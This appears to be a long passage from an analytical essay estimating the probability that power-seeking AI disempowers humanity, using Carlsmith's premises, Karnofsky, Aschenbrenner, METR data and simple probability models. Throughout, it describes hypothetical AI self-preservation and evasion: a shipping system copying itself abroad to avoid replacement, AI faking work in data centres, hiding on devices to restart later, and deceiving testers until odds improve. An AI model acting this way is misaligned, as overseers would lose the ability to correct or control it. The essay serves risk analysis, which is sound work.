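Carlsmith discusses eleven factors that could determine whether AI overpowers humanity. The table applies them to the copies that the shipping company's system made of itself abroad.

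| Factor | How it could help the copies | What could hold them back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability growth | Improved versions can do what the original couldn't | Training takes chips, data and slow trial and error |
| Secrecy | Nobody resists a plan that nobody has noticed | Banks, governments and data centres watch for odd activity, and factories are hard to hide |
| Hacking | It brings in money, information and control of machines | Security tools will have improved too |
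| Computing power | More copies can run, and run faster | Chip plants cost billions of dollars, and other buyers want the chips |
| Money | It pays for servers and workers | The copies start with little and face competitors |
| Automated infrastructure | Factories, drones and grids need no human operators | Many machines may still need people |
| Human labour | People do physical work for pay, promises, a cause or out of fear | Workers can refuse or report what they see |
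| Social influence | Lobbying and propaganda weaken the institutions that might respond | Other groups are lobbying too |
| New technology | Better weapons and manufacturing | Laboratories and experiments take time |
| Coordination | Copies share information faster than human groups do | Systems with different goals may compete |
| Destructive capacity | Threats and attacks make resistance costly | The copies may rely on what they would destroy |

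One of these eleven factors can often make up for another. If copies of the AI can't hack into a data centre, they might rent space in it, and if there are no robots to do a job, they might pay people to do it. Someone who gave each factor a 70% chance of favouring the AI and multiplied the probabilities would get 2%, which is far too low if the AI can win without all of them.

Carlsmith notes that an AI's main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people want. Training might even remove a system's willingness to hurt people directly without removing its tendency to gather power in other ways.

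If there were a war, each side would have advantages. Countries deter nuclear attacks by threatening to retaliate, but an AI system may have no "return address" to retaliate against. It can also keep backups, and diseases don't affect it. But people designed most infrastructure for human use, which is why the shipping system's copies had trouble with spare parts.

### Experts and institutions

An APS system could be the best hacker in the world but still be bad at running a factory or reading a general's intentions. It might also have no way to acquire the missing skills, because training it may have used a large share of the chips its developer could get.

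An AI could also outperform the best individuals without outperforming the best organisations. A system that writes better malicious code than any programmer might still lose to a security agency with thousands of staff, legal powers, satellites and whatever AI tools exist at the time. Carlsmith also distinguishes an AI that is better than humans from one that is "arbitrarily capable". Calling both "superhuman" makes it easy to mistake the first for the second, and then to assume the AI has any ability that the laws of physics permit.

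The defenders' AI might include narrow tools that detect intrusions, systems that actually share human goals, and misaligned systems that behave well as long as people maintain the right incentives. Other misaligned systems might also hinder the attacker, or they might join it.

### The case that AI would win easily

A system has a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead in power to dominate the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that researches better versions of itself until it can hack software everywhere, manipulate people and design cheap weapons that overpower armies. It would also plan well enough to avoid trying anything that humans could detect and stop. If such a system wanted to overpower humanity, its probability of success would be close to 100%. The main uncertainty is whether any system would get that far ahead.

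In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could win without any such powers if there were enough copies of it. If an AI could match a skilled human working remotely from a computer, its developer would have enough computing power to run a huge number of copies, because developing such a system takes far more computation than running it.

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ basic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for

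10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 317 million years. Equivalently, it could run 317 million copies for one year each. That's more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

The result depends heavily on how much computation each copy is assumed to need, but the argument can hold even if that assumption is far off. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation, there would still be about 3 million of them, more than ten times Google's workforce. A better reason for caution is that counting identical workers overstates their strength. Copies of one system share its weaknesses, so a trick that stops one may stop all of them.

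Karnofsky expects the AI systems to keep people from switching off their servers by getting property of their own, perhaps through human allies who rent buildings and servers for them. Alternatively, they could fake their activity, so that a company sees millions of copies working on its products while the copies are really using its data centre as a headquarters. Once a headquarters was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

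Limiting the number of AI systems might not help much. If most of the world's computing power were being used for other things, one escaped system could hack into or rent that computing power and multiply with little competition. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from Carl Shulman, compares this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark.

Karnofsky's essay sets aside whether AI systems would want to overthrow humanity and asks the reader to suppose that humans consistently build systems that coordinate to do so. This is a much stronger assumption than the typical chain makes, which is that *some* misaligned systems seek power. If all the world's AI systems were united against humanity, including those people had counted on for defence, a 90% chance of human defeat seems reasonable. But it would be a mistake to use the 90% in a chain that hasn't established that all the systems would be united.

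### Aschenbrenner's case that people would stop it

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on Carlsmith's report. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) wrote that correcting misaligned AI would be much easier than Carlsmith thought, and gave permanent disempowerment a lower probability.

Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep each other in check. From an American point of view, China is a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and one of the world's largest militaries, yet it hasn't taken over. Amazon's goals also differ from humanity's, but laws and competitors mostly direct its efforts to useful ends. A misaligned AI would likewise face other powerful agents, many of them using AI themselves. Defenders could use AI systems to fight it. They could also cut off its access to chips, if necessary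 by using the navy to stop shipments and missiles to destroy data centres.

On this view, AI could still win in two main ways. One is "foom", a jump in ability so fast that a single system leaves everyone else behind. Aschenbrenner agrees that we'd be doomed if somebody could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a garage, in a world otherwise like ours. The other is deception on an enormous scale, in which many AI systems seem harmless through years of testing and use while people hand them more and more control, and then turn on people together. They would need to control every major military, because any large force left out could resist. Aschenbrenner finds it hard to believe that rivals such as the United States and China would all put the same or very similar systems in charge of their weapons.

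Carlsmith replied within the text of Aschenbrenner's review that people could lose without either of these things happening. For example, several powerful AI systems might each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They could be so evenly matched that none of them could take over the world, while no human institution could compete with any of them. Humans would still end up with no power.

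This is a good answer to the examples of China and Amazon. Both consist of people and depend on them, so competition between them leaves humans in charge whoever wins, while competition between AI systems might not. But the website example shows only that people could lose in a world of many competing systems, not that they probably would.

Carlsmith also doubts that people could easily get one misaligned system to fight another. They'd have to control its incentives well enough to trust it in a war, which is much the same problem as making it safe, and they would be tempted to give it more resources to help it win. Cutting off chips might come too late, because running a trained system takes far less computing power than training it. The system could also buy or steal access, or hide behind a company whose owners didn't know what they were hosting.

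Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagree most about what the deception would require. Aschenbrenner thinks many systems would have to conspire from the start. Carlsmith argues that systems can be misaligned at the same time without working together. If nobody has found a way to align advanced AI, everyone who builds it will build misaligned systems, and many of these might deceive people for their own reasons. Carlsmith expects a good deal of bargaining between humans and moderately capable misaligned AIs, rather than a united AI side, and takes some comfort from this.

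An estimator can account for this disagreement by splitting the premise into cases. For example, they might assign a 30% chance that most powerful AI systems end up working together against people, a 90% chance that AI wins if that happens, and a 15% chance that it wins otherwise.

30% × 90% + 70% × 15% = 37.5%

Someone with Aschenbrenner's doubts might accept the 90% and the 15% but put the chance of cooperation at 5%, which gives about 19%. Someone convinced by the website example would raise the 15% instead. All of these figures are invented, but arguing about the inputs is more useful than arguing about whether the final estimate should be 37.5% or 19%.

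Carlsmith also thinks that methods of controlling misaligned systems are at best a temporary fix if the systems keep improving and nobody learns to align them, so an estimate covering a longer period should be higher than 15%.

### How fast are AI abilities growing?

Aschenbrenner's first exception depends on speed, and there is far more evidence about that now than in 2021. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours about 22 months later.

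The individual measurements are noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March that guess already felt much too low.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size is a little over one doubling, so it would shift the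 forecast date of a 2,000-hour horizon by only about four months.

The gap between tests and real work is larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the extrapolated one. If so, the delay would be longer.

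Models also do worse where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Even so, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. A plan to take over the world would require a lot of this kind of judgment, and nobody could rehearse the plan thousands of times to see what works.

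AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of this at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research by AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence was.

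Progress at twice the earlier rate is fast but falls short of "foom", an extremely rapid jump in AI capability. Carlsmith distinguishes a fast take-off from a concentrated one, in which a single system or group gets far ahead. AI could become more capable very quickly while several developers remain level. But faster progress makes any existing lead more valuable. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer who is 3.6 months ahead has twice the horizon of its rivals. If progress became four times as fast, the same lead would give it a horizon 16 times as long as theirs.

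We should therefore take very rapid growth more seriously than Aschenbrenner did in 2021. The time horizon figures provide little evidence about the rest of the premise, because METR's tasks have no opponent who notices what the model is doing and acts to stop it, and even a project that takes one expert a year is tiny compared with the work of a government.

### What the cryptography discovery tells us

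Evidence about hacking bears more directly on whether AI could overpower humanity. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they existed before the tests. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected.

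A misaligned system that discovered how to break encryption could more easily steal money and take over machines. Anyone estimating whether AI could overpower humanity should raise their probability that AI will be able to get past defences that now seem secure.

The same events are also an example of defence working. The companies told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They say they run such tests because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. Here the defenders heard first because the researchers testing the models chose to tell them. A misaligned system that found a weakness and kept it secret could use it until somebody else had found it and finished the repairs.

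Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately within a few months of each other, which is mild evidence that the leading developers are similarly advanced. It therefore looks slightly less likely that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. This doesn't reduce the worry in Carlsmith's website example, because two equally advanced developers can both have misaligned systems.

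The statement doesn't establish the outcome of a real conflict. It doesn't describe any attack, and the balance should shift as organisations replace their cryptography.

### What a warning would be worth

People could also stop AI by learning from its failed attempts to gain power. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shot" for misaligned power-seeking by a system weak enough to correct, and the break-ins by Mythos 5 seem to qualify. Earlier warnings are more useful because the systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to work out what went wrong. If abilities double every few months, a response that takes two years would be aimed at obsolete systems.

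Aschenbrenner imagines a frightening incident followed by a worldwide moratorium, during which people use narrower AI tools to solve alignment. Carlsmith agrees that weaker systems might help solve the problem, but thinks a moratorium on such a profitable industry would be hard to achieve. He also thinks that an attempt to overpower humanity that was frightening enough to cause a moratorium would have a good chance of succeeding. This is Soares's point about the narrow range between attempts too weak to cause a moratorium and attempts that succeed.

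Aschenbrenner replies with examples of excessive caution. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects. No country in 2020 deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines, though doing so might have made vaccines available six months sooner and given that country a huge advantage. These examples are decent evidence that competition does not always defeat caution. But AI differs from a new vaccine because companies would already be making money from it and people would already depend on it.

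Humanity does have some record of restraint. Carlsmith points out that countries have held back from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons, and that fewer have nuclear weapons than one might have predicted in 1950. Restraint is harder when it means giving up an advantage. If the safe way to build AI is slower or produces a weaker system (a disadvantage researchers call an "alignment tax"), careful developers will fall behind careless ones unless rules bind both.

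People might never correct some failures. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that people would reverse every power grab short of world takeover, but Carlsmith imagines an AI that copies itself onto the internet, quietly earns money and improves itself, and becomes another of the world's unsolved problems.

Warnings might also stop just before they were most needed. Karnofsky compares AI takeover to a civil war, in which people who hate their government mostly avoid doomed attacks, then rise up together when they see a chance of winning. Carlsmith describes a similar but unplanned uprising, in which a misaligned system that has been behaving well to avoid getting caught might rebel once other systems have caused enough chaos to improve its chances. Many AI systems could therefore turn on people at about the same time without conspiring, which makes Aschenbrenner's second exception more plausible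 than it sounds.

### A model of attempts and successes

An AI that waits for a good opportunity makes fewer attempts, and a larger share of them succeed. A simple model shows how this affects the overall risk. Suppose the AI knows its probability of success and tries only if that probability is above a threshold, *t*. Suppose also that we don't know this probability and consider it equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

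The chance that it tries is 1 − *t*. If it does try, its probability of success lies somewhere between *t* and 1, and the average is (1 + *t*)/2. The chance that it tries and succeeds is the product:

(1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2 = (1 − *t*²)/2

| Threshold *t* | AI tries | Succeeds, if it tries | Tries and succeeds | Tries and fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 65% | 45.5% | 24.5% |
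| 0.6 | 40% | 80% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

As the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 65% to 80%, but the overall risk falls from 45.5% to 32% because the chance of an attempt drops from 70% to 40%. Multiplying the 70% chance of an attempt at the lower threshold by the 80% chance of success at the higher one would give 56%, which isn't the risk at either threshold.

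The last column shows how many warnings people would get from failed attempts. At a threshold of 0.3, about one attempt fails for every two that succeed, but at 0.9 only one fails for every 19 that succeed. A long period without incidents could therefore mean that AI systems don't want power, or that they want it and are waiting for better odds.

The threshold depends on what the AI stands to lose. Suppose it values success at 100 points, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 30. An attempt with a 30% chance of success is worth 30 points on average, the same as cooperating, so *t* is 0.3. If people offered it a better deal worth 60 points, *t* would be 0.6. Threatening to replace it lowers *t*. The shipping company's system had nothing to gain from cooperating once it learned of the replacement, so even a poor chance was worth taking.

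An AI can also misjudge its chances. Suppose *t* is 0.3 but the AI overestimates its chance of success by 20 percentage points, so it tries whenever its true chance is above 10%. It then tries 90% of the time and succeeds in 55% of those attempts. The chance of a successful takeover rises only from 45.5% to 49.5%, while the chance of a failed one rises from 24.5% to 40.5%. If people learn from failures, this overconfidence could make later systems less dangerous.

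The model's main weakness is that it covers only one decision at one time. An AI with a 50% chance of success and a threshold of 60% does nothing this year, but it may try next year if its chance has risen to 70%. Deterrence might then only postpone the attempt, and the 32% would understate the risk over a longer period. The AI could also lose its opportunity by waiting if defences improved faster than it did.

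Better defences make the AI less likely to try to overpower humanity and less likely to succeed if it tries. Suppose they halve its probability of success in every situation, so that this probability is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 instead of between 0 and 1. If the AI tries only when the probability is above 0.3, it now tries 40% of the time instead of 70%, and succeeds in 40% of its attempts instead of 65%. The risk falls from 45.5% to 16%, a drop of almost two thirds. An estimator who lowered only the overpowering premise would multiply 70% by 40% and get 28%, which is too high because the defences also discourage some of the attempts counted in the power-seeking premise.

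## Estimating whether the loss of power would be permanent

When AI systems overpower humanity, people can't stop them, so any recovery depends on something changing afterwards. Machines might wear out, the systems might fight each other, or people might find a weapon they didn't have before. Estimating the permanence premise means estimating the probability that no such change ever gives people their power back.

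The probability that a loss of power would be permanent depends on how strictly the previous premise defines overpowering. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used the condition "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The 2026 edition changed this to regaining control being "extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats the costly and impossible cases as separate problems, where people need plans for responding to the former but can only try to prevent the latter.

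Suppose AI gains the upper hand in 100 futures. In 40 of them, people could still win by accepting terrible losses, and in 30 of those they eventually do. In the other 60, people can't win whatever losses they accept, but they recover in 6 of them after circumstances change. An estimator who counts all 100 futures as overpowering should put the chance that the loss of power is permanent at 64%, while one who counts only the 60 should put it at 90%. The stricter estimator has to add separately the 10 futures in which people could have won but never accepted the losses.

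### Why AI might keep the power it gained

An AI system that took power to pursue some goal would usually have the same reason to keep it, since people who regained power might delete the system or change its goal. But many human rulers have wanted to stay in power and failed.

In *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky listed long-term stability among the weakest points of his own argument that this century could shape the very long run. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the case in much more detail. It calls a feature of the future locked in if its long-run outcome was uncertain before some date and is much less uncertain afterwards.

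Arguments that the loss of power would be permanent begin with the reasons governments have fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Rulers also die and leave successors with different ideas, soldiers change sides, and new technology spreads new values. An AI government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Its leaders wouldn't age, and it could use AI systems that shared its goals as soldiers and police.

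An AI regime could also store its goals as digital data in many places and use error-correcting codes to repair small faults. Even with perfect storage, a system's goals could shift as it learns. A cautious regime might therefore start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, or ask several systems and follow the majority. If each of three systems has an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least two have drifted is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The vote helps much less if the same experience changes all three in the same way.

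Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could survive most outside threats too. It could prepare for an asteroid impact by building energy sources that don't need sunlight, and it would have the resources to monitor anyone who might build a dangerous weapon. They are fairly confident about storage and defence but less sure that a regime could prevent all drift. They are especially confident that stability is possible for millions of years on Earth, partly because a regime could halt economic and technological progress.

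The argument for lock-in is about what would be feasible for a regime that already dominates the world and knows how to give AI the goals it intends. A misaligned AI would probably come to power in a world where nobody knew how to do this, and it might be no better than its makers at building successors that share its goals. However, humans stay disempowered as long as every later ruler excludes them. An AI regime could abandon its original goal and go through civil wars without ever returning power to humans. Permanent disempowerment therefore requires much less stability than locking in one goal.

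A regime that is secure for only a few decades could also use that time to make itself secure for centuries. Suppose people have a 10% chance of regaining power in the first decade. If the chance stays at 10% in each later decade, they have a 65% chance of regaining power within a century and will almost certainly do so eventually. If the chance halves every decade, the probability that they ever regain power is only about 19%. The first decade is the same in both cases, so anyone estimating permanence has to consider whether the regime would keep getting stronger.

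Human extinction would by itself make the loss of power permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that extinction needs its own argument, because people live in widely separated places and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Bringing down every government wouldn't kill everyone. But even if most people survived a takeover, an AI regime that lasted for centuries could still cause extinction later.

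### What could give people their power back

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that advanced AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. Some of these might be enough for it to survive in a single region. The shipping company's system lost control because it lacked one of the five, factories that could make spare parts without people.

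If AI took power while it still depended on human workers, those workers would have leverage, but a capable AI would try to end that dependence. If it could build its own factories within five years, people would have about five years in which refusing to work might bring it down. Any resulting breakdown would also hurt people, because they need the same electricity as the AI.

Rival AI systems might overthrow the ruling one. That would help people only if the winner was willing to obey them or needed their support. If a rival has a 50% chance of overthrowing the ruling AI, and people have a 20% chance of regaining power when that happens, their chance of recovering this way is 10%. Counting every overthrow as a human recovery would overstate that chance as 50%.

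Bargains seem more promising when AI hasn't won completely. Carlsmith imagines people sharing power with a misaligned system because it controls weapons that would make further fighting extremely destructive, or people confining its influence to a limited domain. People would still have some power, so his fifth premise would be false for as long as the bargain lasted. Counting a bargain as a lasting escape ignores the risk that it later collapses in the AI's favour. A 2% chance of such a collapse each year would mean a 64% chance within 50 years.

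People might also keep partial control. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level needn't mean losing it at a higher one. People who no longer run the power grid but still have farms, courts and radio networks could use them to regain control. Chin and colleagues also note that a group can lose the ability to set goals if its members can't come together to choose. A regime that fed everyone but prevented them from organising might therefore be harder to remove than one that let people go hungry but allowed them to meet.

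### Defeating a rogue AI and keeping it defeated

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a rogue AI into two steps. Containment cuts the AI off from the infrastructure it needs, and neutralisation removes the threat before people turn that infrastructure back on. Containment might affect only one data centre in a mild incident. In the worst cases it would mean shutting down power and production over large areas, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve a shutdown on that scale for when humanity is about to be disempowered.

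Even if people stopped a rogue AI by shutting down the networks, it might return. The AI could hide pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. Once the program found signs that people were relaxing the shutdown, it would restart the AI, which could then learn from its first defeat. People could prevent this by leaving the networks off indefinitely or replacing the hardware, but Gruetzemacher thinks they would be unlikely to do so unless the damage was already close to existential.

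*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures: a global internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse set off high in the atmosphere, and specialised AI tools. According to Vox's discussion of Vermeer's research, destroying a rogue AI might require shutting down large parts of the internet. But Gruetzemacher notes that Vermeer considers a complete shutdown particularly difficult. The AI tools could include one that hunts the rogue system, though Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so people would have to trust it.

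*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises are beginning to give governments some material for planning. They are more relevant to whether AI would overpower humanity than to whether the loss of power would be permanent, because the officials can still give orders.

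Some preparations could help even after a takeover. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that stop working unless equipment under human control keeps renewing their authorisation, and giving power plants physical off switches that hackers can't bypass. The aim is to make recovery possible where it would otherwise be impossible, even if it requires extreme sacrifice. Secure food supplies would make people more willing to accept that sacrifice. These measures are most useful if the AI can't remove them first, so they should count for less when estimating the chance of recovery in a future where AI has already run the factories for ten years.

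### Combining catastrophe and recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki express the total risk as

P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without the catastrophe)

The catastrophe is a specified civilization-scale disaster in which AI plays a part, and p_cat is its probability. E means that at least one of three permanent outcomes happens: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, or the permanent loss of human influence. Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens, so 1 − Q_cat is the probability of E in that case. The last term covers cases where E happens without the catastrophe, such as through a gradual handover of decisions to AI.

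Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but some can be calculated from the 1,000 futures of the shipping system. If the catastrophe is AI overpowering humanity, p_cat is 20% and Q_cat is 50%. Gradual handover adds 2 percentage points, so the total is 20% × 50% + 2% = 12%, the same as before.

This assumes that people who regain power have also avoided the other two outcomes. Suppose that in a tenth of the futures where they regain power, the fighting has destroyed so much that civilization can never be rebuilt. Q_cat is then 45% instead of 50%, and the total is 13%. A chain that includes only the probability that people regain control would miss the extra percentage point.

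Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of influence would also be wrong unless the outcomes were independent. Suppose that after a catastrophe those chances are 80%, 70% and 50%. Their product is 28%. But if every extinction counts as a collapse, and every collapse as a loss of influence, the chance of avoiding all three is 50%.

### Why better prevention can make recovery look worse

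Sienicki and Sienicki warn that Q_cat can fall even when the world becomes safer. Suppose governments introduce monitoring that catches most clumsy takeovers, which are the easiest to reverse, but few skilful ones. The takeovers it misses would then be harder to reverse on average.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeovers that people reverse | 100 in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 |
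| Takeovers that last | 100 in 1,000 | 80 in 1,000 |
| Chance of recovery after a takeover | 50% | 20% |
| Risk of a lasting takeover | 10% | 8% |

The monitoring prevented 20 permanent losses and 80 temporary ones. The chance of recovery still drops from 50% to 20%, because most of the remaining takeovers are the skilful ones, so somebody who looked only at that figure would wrongly think the monitoring had backfired.

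The opposite mistake is to count the halving of takeovers by monitoring but leave the chance of recovery at 50%, which gives an estimated risk of 5% instead of the correct 8%. Anyone who lowers the overpowering premise because of better defences should therefore ask which takeovers those defences would stop, and adjust the permanence premise to match.

### When takeovers repeat

Recovering from one takeover doesn't prevent another. If five independent takeovers each have an 80% chance of being temporary, the chance that at least one is permanent is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

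| Number of takeovers | Chance that at least one lasts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

To keep the risk from five takeovers down to 20%, people would need about a 96% chance of reversing each one.

Independence is a strong assumption. People might learn from each recovery, so that their chance of reversing the next takeover rises from 80% to 90%, then 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%. The chance that at least one of the five takeovers lasts would then be about 34%. But AI might improve faster than people. If the chance of reversal fell by 10 percentage points each time, from 80% to 40%, the chance of a lasting takeover would be 93%.

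The outcomes of the five takeovers might also share a cause. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will always depend on human labour, and that this dependence would always let people recover. There is then an 80% chance that people would reverse all five takeovers. In the worst case, they would fail to reverse even the first if AI did not always depend on them, so the chance of a lasting takeover would be 20% however many attempts there were.

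Five worldwide takeovers may sound far-fetched, but even the possibility of a second affects the permanence premise. Suppose each takeover has a 20% chance of lasting, and each reversal has a 50% chance of being followed by another takeover. Let L be the probability that some takeover eventually lasts, once the first has happened. Either the first one lasts, or people reverse it and face the same situation again with probability 50%:

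L = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × L

Solving this gives L = 0.2/0.6, or about 33%. If the previous premise in the chain is that AI overpowers humanity *at least once*, the probability of permanence should be about 33%. The 20% is only the probability that the first takeover lasts.

### Would permanent disempowerment be a catastrophe?

A permanent arrangement is not necessarily bad. Finnveden and colleagues note that people might want to protect some basic human rights for a very long time, or permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilization. An argument that ends in existential catastrophe therefore needs a reason why permanent rule by AI would be bad, even if that reason is part of another premise.

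Carlsmith's 95% estimate applies to disempowerment that is both permanent and unintended. It reflects his doubt that intelligence alone would give AI good objectives. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave the same premise 40%. Using their figure would reduce his total estimate from 5.1% to 2.2%.

One hopeful argument is that very intelligent systems might treat weaker beings well for strategic reasons, because they would want similar treatment from others. Carlsmith finds this argument hard to evaluate, but thinks relying on it would be unwise when AI is much more powerful than people. Such incentives depend on an agent's situation, and intelligent humans have committed many atrocities.

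His worry doesn't depend on humans having a special right to rule, since some AI systems may deserve moral concern and could eventually have just claims to political rights. Sienicki and Sienicki say that if an assessment allows successors to carry on humanity's prospects, it might have to reclassify even human extinction.

The prosperous humans with no say are a harder case. Gruetzemacher expects that an irreversible loss of control would usually lead to a less than ideal future, but not always to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki require the loss of influence to be extensive enough to limit humanity's future potential, and judging this involves deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

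How much humanity would lose depends on what we compare the AI's future with. Suppose the best future open to humanity is worth 100 points, but wars and bad governments mean that people would achieve only 20 on average. AI rulers then take over and reliably produce a future worth 30. That is 70% less than the best people could have done, but 50% more than they would probably have done.

Carlsmith discusses both ways of measuring potential without choosing between them. The first can count futures that are possible but extremely unlikely. Under the second, oddly, just learning bad news, such as that the universe is much smaller than we thought, could count as an existential catastrophe.

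Permanent losses of power also tend to be worse, because killing everyone is both the surest way to prevent a recovery and one of the worst things AI could do. Suppose that AI which overpowers humanity has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that if it leaves people alive, they have a 40% chance of regaining power. The loss is then permanent in 30% + 70% × 60% = 72% of cases, and extinction makes up 42% of these permanent cases, compared with 30% of all cases.

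Someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe, and permanent rule over survivors 60% likely to be one, should assign the final premise a probability of about 76%. Using the original 30% share for extinction would give 72%. The difference would be larger if survivors usually recovered. If they had a 90% chance of recovering, extinction would account for 81% of the permanent losses, and the final premise's probability should be about 92%.

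## How reviewers and superforecasters filled in the same chain

More than thirty other people have assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises. They answered nearly the same questionnaire, so we can see where each of them disagreed with him.

Outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report read a draft and filled in a form that summarised each part of the argument and asked for a rough probability of each premise, supposing the earlier ones were true. For anyone unsure what such a number means, the form suggested comparing bets. If you would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if a claim is true, you think the claim is less than 10% likely. Carlsmith (2021) published the first reviews that December in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and later added others, bringing the total to twelve. The reviewers include philosophers such as Tarsney and Thorstad,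 forecasters such as Eli Lifland, and a software engineer on an AI research team identified only as Anonymous 1.

The reviewers could see Carlsmith's numbers, and some used them. Aschenbrenner explicitly accepted three of the six. A reviewer's exact agreement with Carlsmith on a number is therefore weak evidence that the number is right.

Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, ran the second exercise. In September 2022 it collected answers from 21 superforecasters working alone, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. They then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. The forecasters made their last updates in May 2023. The group's figure for each premise is the median of all final answers.

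Everyone answered before AI models could finish a full day of skilled software work, so these aren't current forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 12% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2043. The answers are still a good record of how people use a chain like this. No comparable panel seems to have filled in the six premises since 2023. Newer premise-by-premise estimates, such as the blogger's chain of escape routes, mostly come from individuals who chose their own premises.

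### The reviewers' numbers

Nine reviewers gave a probability for every premise. The table shows the product of their first three answers, lists the last three separately, and includes Carlsmith's answers for comparison.

| Reviewer | Premises 1–3 together | 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 5. Permanent disempowerment | 6. Existential catastrophe | Premises 4–6 together | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
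| Kokotajlo | 52% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 84% | 65% |
| Lifland | 44% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 68% | 30% |
| Nanda | 23% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 40% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 32% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% | 12% |
| *Carlsmith* | 21% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 25% | 5% |
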